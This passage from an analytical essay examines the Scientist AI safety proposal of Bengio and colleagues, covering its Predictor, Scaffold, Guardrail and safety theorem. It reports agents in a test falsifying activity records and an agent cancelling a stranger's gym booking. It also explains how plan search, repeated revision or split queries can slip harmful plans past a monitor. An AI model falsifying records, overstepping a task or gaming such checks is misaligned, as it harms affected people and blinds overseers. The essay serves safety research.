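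The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecast. It might predict that publishing a 5% chance of a bank failing would keep customers calm and that publishing 90% would start a run, so either number would be accurate once published. Choosing which number to publish would therefore affect whether the bank fails. The design leaves that choice to code outside the model, and that code has to follow a written rule, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

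That code is the Scaffold. It contains any agency the system has, in a form people can audit. The Scaffold may also get proposals from a conventional, untrusted agent and check them with the Predictor.

This check is the Guardrail. Before the Scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, it asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H is if it goes ahead and if it does not. It then compares the two on a log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

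Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

The Scaffold withholds the output if Δ reaches a threshold α. With α set to 0.5, it withholds an answer that raises the chance of H from 0.1% to 0.2% (Δ = 0.69) but allows one that raises it to only 0.11% (Δ ≈ 0.095). *AI Safety* gives the example of a scaffold proposing to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares these estimates with preset limits.

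People have to define H and choose α. The rule also treats doing nothing as the safe option, which would be wrong for a system that decides whether to call an ambulance. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

The central theorem of their 2026 paper is about which Predictor the training produces. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights, so there is some probability that it produces a dangerous Predictor. At every stage of training, the theorem gives:

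P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

All randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the target. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group.

Before training, the dangerous fraction of each group is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average over the groups, so it can't exceed this bound either. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is also a billion, the bound is 100% and the theorem provides no reassurance. Its value therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that both factors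 are small.

For R_shell, the reason is that the harms would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor serving as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could severely harm 100 users, but only if the Guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the 1% illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

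The example's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery could misjudge thousands of replies for the same reason, so a single misconception might be enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in an appendix, which is that dangerous Predictors could be much more common than they expect if the errors that matter for harm have little effect on the loss.

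For C_bad, the reason is that training never rewards harm, so it does not search for dangerous Predictors. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training does favour, such as accuracy. This argument is plausible, and training of this kind does differ here from reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world. But the theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

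Bengio and colleagues also propose a stricter mathematical condition on training, which is roughly that it must treat futures that are equally likely at the outset alike. For example, suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both above and below, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries a situation has. They also say the condition is hard to test from outside.

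Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss, but finding none would not confirm it. Randomly initialised Predictors are also almost never accurate, so researchers would have hardly any to examine at the level of accuracy that matters most.

The safety argument also rests on the assumption that an ideal Predictor would be safe behind the Guardrail for a whole run. Suppose the Scaffold releases 50 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.095. Each answer passes the threshold of 0.5, but if the increases add up, the chance of H rises from 0.1% to about 10%. A real system would need a risk budget for the whole run, which the paper leaves to future work.

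### What lies outside the proof

The paper's scope excludes "misuse by humans who intentionally deploy an honest SAI Predictor in harmful ways", where SAI stands for Scientist AI, and "the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the SAI Predictor". It also excludes honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, and deployments in which several Predictors interact.

The proof therefore covers hidden goals in the weights, but not who writes the scaffold or what goal they give it, so it does not refute the main claim of the scaffolding argument. Someone who has the weights can write a scaffold with no Guardrail. Someone who can only send queries has less freedom if the developer runs the Guardrail on its own servers, because the Guardrail runs its check before any answer reaches the user's software. A user could still split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless.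 The Guardrail can take earlier queries into account, but only if it can detect that they are related.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed misuses that would not require an agent, such as designing biological weapons or tailoring propaganda to influence an election. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". For that reason, LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop Scientist AI, has a board that will help it make difficult decisions.

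### From a question to a plan

With Karnofsky's formula from 2011, a scaffold can turn the Predictor's probabilities into a plan for bringing about X. It can also work backwards by asking the Predictor what someone probably did in a world where X happened. Neither method changes the Predictor's weights or gives it a preference for X.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that requests for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, meaning steps that help with almost any aim, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown. A Predictor without goals can still output these steps, because they appear in plans that work. If the plan most likely to succeed involves disabling a monitoring program, an honest answer includes that step. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a possible case of the same problem, in which a question about curing cancer leads to instructions for building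 an agent.

An ordinary request can lead an agent to cause harm. *AI Safety* describes how an Australian man asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but it could not restore the place. An auditor who read the goal in that agent's scaffold would have found nothing wrong with it. A Guardrail might have stopped the cancellation if its definition of harm covered losing a place in a gym class.

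### Selection against a safety check

A Guardrail that works well on single plans can fail when a scaffold chooses among thousands. Suppose a water company wants to cut costs, and its scaffold collects 10,000 plans. Of these, 500 would make the water unsafe, for instance by skipping inspections. The Guardrail misses 1% of the harmful plans, so five of them pass on average. Suppose also that it approves all 9,500 harmless plans.

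If the scaffold picked an approved plan at random, it would choose a harmful one about once in 1,900 runs. But the company wants the largest saving, so the scaffold ranks the plans by savings. Skipping inspections saves money, which puts harmful plans near the top. In the worst case, every harmful plan saves more than every harmless one, so the scaffold chooses a harmful plan whenever the Guardrail approves at least one. If the Guardrail's errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

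| Harmful plans that the Guardrail misses | Average number that pass | Harmful choice, picking at random | Harmful choice, ranking by savings (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.05% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.005% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.0005% | 5% |
| 0.002% | 0.01 | 0.0001% | 1% |

Cases less extreme than the worst one are still bad. If each harmful plan has a one-in-ten chance of saving more than the best harmless plan, a scaffold whose Guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans chooses a harmful plan about 39% of the time. The Guardrail also has to improve as the search grows. To keep the worst-case chance of choosing a harmful plan at 1%, it can miss only one harmful plan in 50,000 here, and one in 500,000 if the scaffold considers ten times as many plans.

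Revising rejected plans causes the same problem. *AI Safety* lists asking for a revised plan as one possible response to a warning. If each version of a harmful plan had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 69 versions would pass is about 50%.

The water company example shows that an honest Predictor and a readable scaffold can together make a harmful system. The safety theorem relies on harm needing many coordinated errors, which training does not encourage. In this example, one uncoordinated error is enough, because the Guardrail judges each plan as a whole and the scaffold searches 10,000 judgments for errors it can exploit. This does not contradict the theorem, since the paper's guarantee does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

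Bengio and colleagues partly address this by proposing to set thresholds conservatively and withhold outputs when the Predictor is uncertain. Their 2025 design rejects an output if it probably violates any plausible interpretation of a safety rule. Their examples of acceptable criteria for a Scaffold's choices are measures of accuracy and safety, not payoff. They leave more capable scaffolds to future work.

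A builder could also give up some of the payoff for safety. If the scaffold picked at random from the best tenth of the approved plans, about 950 of them, it would choose a harmful one at most about 0.5% of the time. This seems a good trade, though a company under pressure to cut costs may not accept it.

The Guardrail also needs accurate information about what it is judging. According to *AI Safety*, the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A Guardrail that relied on such a record would assess the wrong command. The 2025 paper also requires a Guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which could be hard if that AI has had agentic training and the Predictor has not.

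### Other objections and replies

A Predictor could develop a hidden goal even though nothing in its training rewarded one. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the model's stated reasoning or require many coordinated errors on safety questions. A trained Explainer proposes intermediate statements for a difficult question, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. An explanation that did not support its conclusion would violate the rules of probability, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that a model might have knowledge it can't put into words, so this reply is incomplete. In a talk summarised as *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

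Some readers of the 2025 paper thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One reply is that training methods lie on a spectrum, from training a system for years on a company's share price to scoring a model on each answer separately. Even if the line is blurred, a dangerous agent seems much less likely to emerge from the second kind of training. But a developer might need far more computing power to reach a given level of ability that way, and the larger model might develop some agency in the process. Nobody has measured whether this added risk outweighs the safety gained from the training method.

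*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a model can't learn what causes what without acting, because a correlation in fixed data usually has several possible causal explanations. This is too strong, since the data can include the results of experiments that people have run. The 2025 paper also describes how the Predictor could help choose the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories. People would run them, and the results would go into a later dataset.

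That process is slower than letting a model experiment for itself, and according to the same essay, Scientist AI will always lag behind laboratories that allow this. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Scaffold can search, run code and consult databases, so the Predictor does not need to be an agent. They also expect the Predictor to retain whatever an ordinary language model could learn from the same data, but they have not tested this.

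The reply about the Scaffold shows that the system can act, but not that it will act well. Much of current agents' competence on long tasks seems to come from agentic training, and the paper warns that the proof would no longer apply if the Predictor were trained on the results of its own actions. Developers who want a competitive agent would therefore be tempted to give up the guarantee. According to Wiblin, Bengio believes that the honest Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, while critics doubt that the approach is solid enough or will be ready in time. The July 2026 paper leaves safety cases for such agents to future work.

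### Three separate guarantees

People who call a non-agentic model safe may mean that the model has no hidden goals, that the system contains no agent, or that nobody can use it for harm. These are different guarantees, and non-agentic training mainly helps ensure that the model has no hidden goals.

Scientist AI makes a reasoned but conditional case for that guarantee. The guarantee would be valuable even if scaffolds were common. A model with goals of its own could slant its advice to every user, including careful ones, and could hide its abilities in the competence tests that developers need to run. With an honest Predictor, a dangerous goal has to come from a person's request or from the way somebody's software turns answers into actions, and both are easier to inspect than a model's weights.

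Whether the system contains an agent depends on what people connect to the model. Someone could build an agent with hardly any software. For example, a company's staff could perform the scaffold's loop by hand, carrying out every recommendation and reporting the results back to the model each evening. A developer who wants to prevent people from building an agent has to control access to the model and monitor its use. Bengio and colleagues hope that others will eventually build safe agents around the Predictor, so they don't promise that the whole system will be free of agents.

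Preventing harmful use is harder still, because a single correct answer about how to make a virus more contagious could be enough. The Guardrail can refuse such questions while the developer controls all access to the Predictor, but anyone with stolen or published weights could run the Predictor without it. According to the 2025 paper, the Predictor should become more accurate and safer as developers train it with more computing power. Greater accuracy would also make it more useful to anyone who has the weights and wants to cause harm.
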